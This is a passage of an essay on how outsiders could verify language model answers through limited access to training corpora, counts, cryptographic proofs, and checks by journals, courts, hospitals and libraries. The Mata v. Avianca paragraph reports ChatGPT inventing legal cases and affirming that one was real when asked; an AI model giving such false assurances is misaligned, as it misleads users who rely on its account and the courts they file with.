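Even a perfect membership test would show the curator only whether one passage was in the corpus, not how many other documents give the poet's birthplace or whether they agree. The usual versions of the test also need token probabilities.

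### Letting outsiders search in confidence

A developer could keep its corpus private and still let an auditor search it. The Commission's notice recommends only that providers tell rightsholders and others with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped protected works from a particular website. This disclosure is voluntary, and it wouldn't show whether the corpus contains a particular fact. The AI Office supervises the summaries but doesn't check whether a model trained on specific works.

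Litigation has given outsiders more access. In its copyright case against OpenAI, *The New York Times* obtained the right to search the company's training data on virtual machines that OpenAI provided. By November 2024, the newspaper's side had spent more than 150 hours searching. That month, according to its lawyers, OpenAI engineers accidentally erased the search data on one of the machines. The case shows that outsiders can inspect a closed corpus without the developer publishing it, though slowly and on equipment the developer controls.

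Checking facts would require much less access than reading documents. An auditor could submit a list of poets and receive a document count for each, given as a range such as 0, 1–10, 11–100 or more than 100. These ranges would be precise enough to separate common subjects from rare ones. A brief search found no developer that offers such counts.

### Cryptographic proofs

An auditor who receives a count has to trust that the developer searched the right corpus. Cryptography could reduce the need for that trust. Before training, the developer would publish a hash of the corpus, a short string computed from the files that changes if they change. Later, the developer could prove that a count came from files that match the hash.

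projectvail, in *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance*, describes two technologies for this kind of proof. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that can vouch for which program it ran.

The developer would also have to prove that it trained the model on that corpus and nothing else. Training takes far more computation than answering a question, and projectvail, a blog that reports no experiments, notes that tools for proving where an answer came from are closer to practical use. Those tools would already help a checker, because her test results apply only to the model she tested, and a company could replace that model without telling her.

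The blog also suggests that confirming a topic was in the training data can increase confidence in an answer. That goes too far, because the data may mention the topic only once or mostly repeat a myth about it.

### Why developers withhold the data

Developers regard the mix of their training data as a trade secret, and the Commission accepts this in part. It designed its form to protect exactly how providers select data. Mondaq reports that xAI made a similar argument against AB 2013 when it sued California shortly before the law took effect. A federal judge refused to block the law, according to *California's Data Transparency Law*, a post by AI CERTS, which sells AI certificates.

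Commentators at the Institute for Law & AI, cited in *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, reply that OpenAI and Anthropic complied, so it must be possible to comply with the law without giving away secrets. This is a point against xAI's lawsuit, but it doesn't show that developers could publish counts without harming themselves, because the two companies published only very general information.

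Copyright gives developers another motive to keep training data secret, because authors could search an index for their own books and then sue. One stated purpose of the EU summary is to help rightsholders, so legislators have already rejected the risk of lawsuits as a reason to disclose nothing. Licensed archives are a harder case, since the contract may forbid the developer from showing the text to anyone else.

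Privacy is the best reason not to open an index to everyone. Web text contains personal details that are hard to find while they stay scattered, and a search tool would bring them together. Returning only counts doesn't fully solve this, because even a single match for a person's name next to the name of a disease reveals something about that person.

Finally, people could manipulate what they can see. If readers treated a high count as a sign of reliability, a company could publish 500 copies of a flattering claim for the next crawl to collect. Secrecy offers only limited protection, because it is already widely known that developers use Common Crawl.

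These are good reasons not to publish a whole corpus, but much weaker reasons not to give an auditor a limited number of counts, reported in broad ranges and excluding the names of people who are not public figures.

### Who would do the checking, and who would answer for it

Kelly argues in the preprint that institutions designed their verification methods for accountable authors, and that these methods are poorly suited to language model outputs. Kelly doesn't say who should carry out the new checks. Existing rules mostly establish who is to blame for an error and let that person decide how to check for errors.

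Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Since 2023 the committee has held that a chatbot can't be an author, because it can't be responsible for the accuracy of the work. Human authors must disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for everything they submit. A journal could easily use software to confirm that every cited paper exists. But someone has to read the paper to judge whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and reviewers seldom have time to open every reference.

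Courts have reached much the same position. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had replied yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Courts have an advantage over journals because the opposing side has a strong reason to look up every citation. In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases.

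A hospital has no opponent to catch its errors, and those errors can do more harm. It can't count how often a subject appears in a commercial model's training data, but it can write test questions about the drugs it prescribes and have its pharmacists mark the answers. It should also require the supplier to tell it when the model changes, since the test results would then be out of date. A doctor who acts on an answer remains responsible for her patient, but she can't reasonably be the only safeguard if the hospital chose the system and never tested it.

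Libraries are well placed to do the shared work because they have subject specialists, reference collections and access to databases that most readers can't afford. A library with a strong Italian collection could maintain several hundred test questions about Italian writers, rerun them when a new model comes out, and publish separate error rates for famous and obscure writers. The curator then wouldn't have to test 1,000 claims herself. The library would have to keep some questions private, because those questions could otherwise end up in the next model's training data.

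Independent auditors would be needed only for checks that depend on the developer's cooperation, such as corpus counts. A developer that pays the auditor can choose one that asks for little, so it would be better for a regulator or a group of customers to hire and pay the auditor. The auditor could be responsible for the accuracy of its count, but the museum would still be responsible for the birthplace it prints on the wall.
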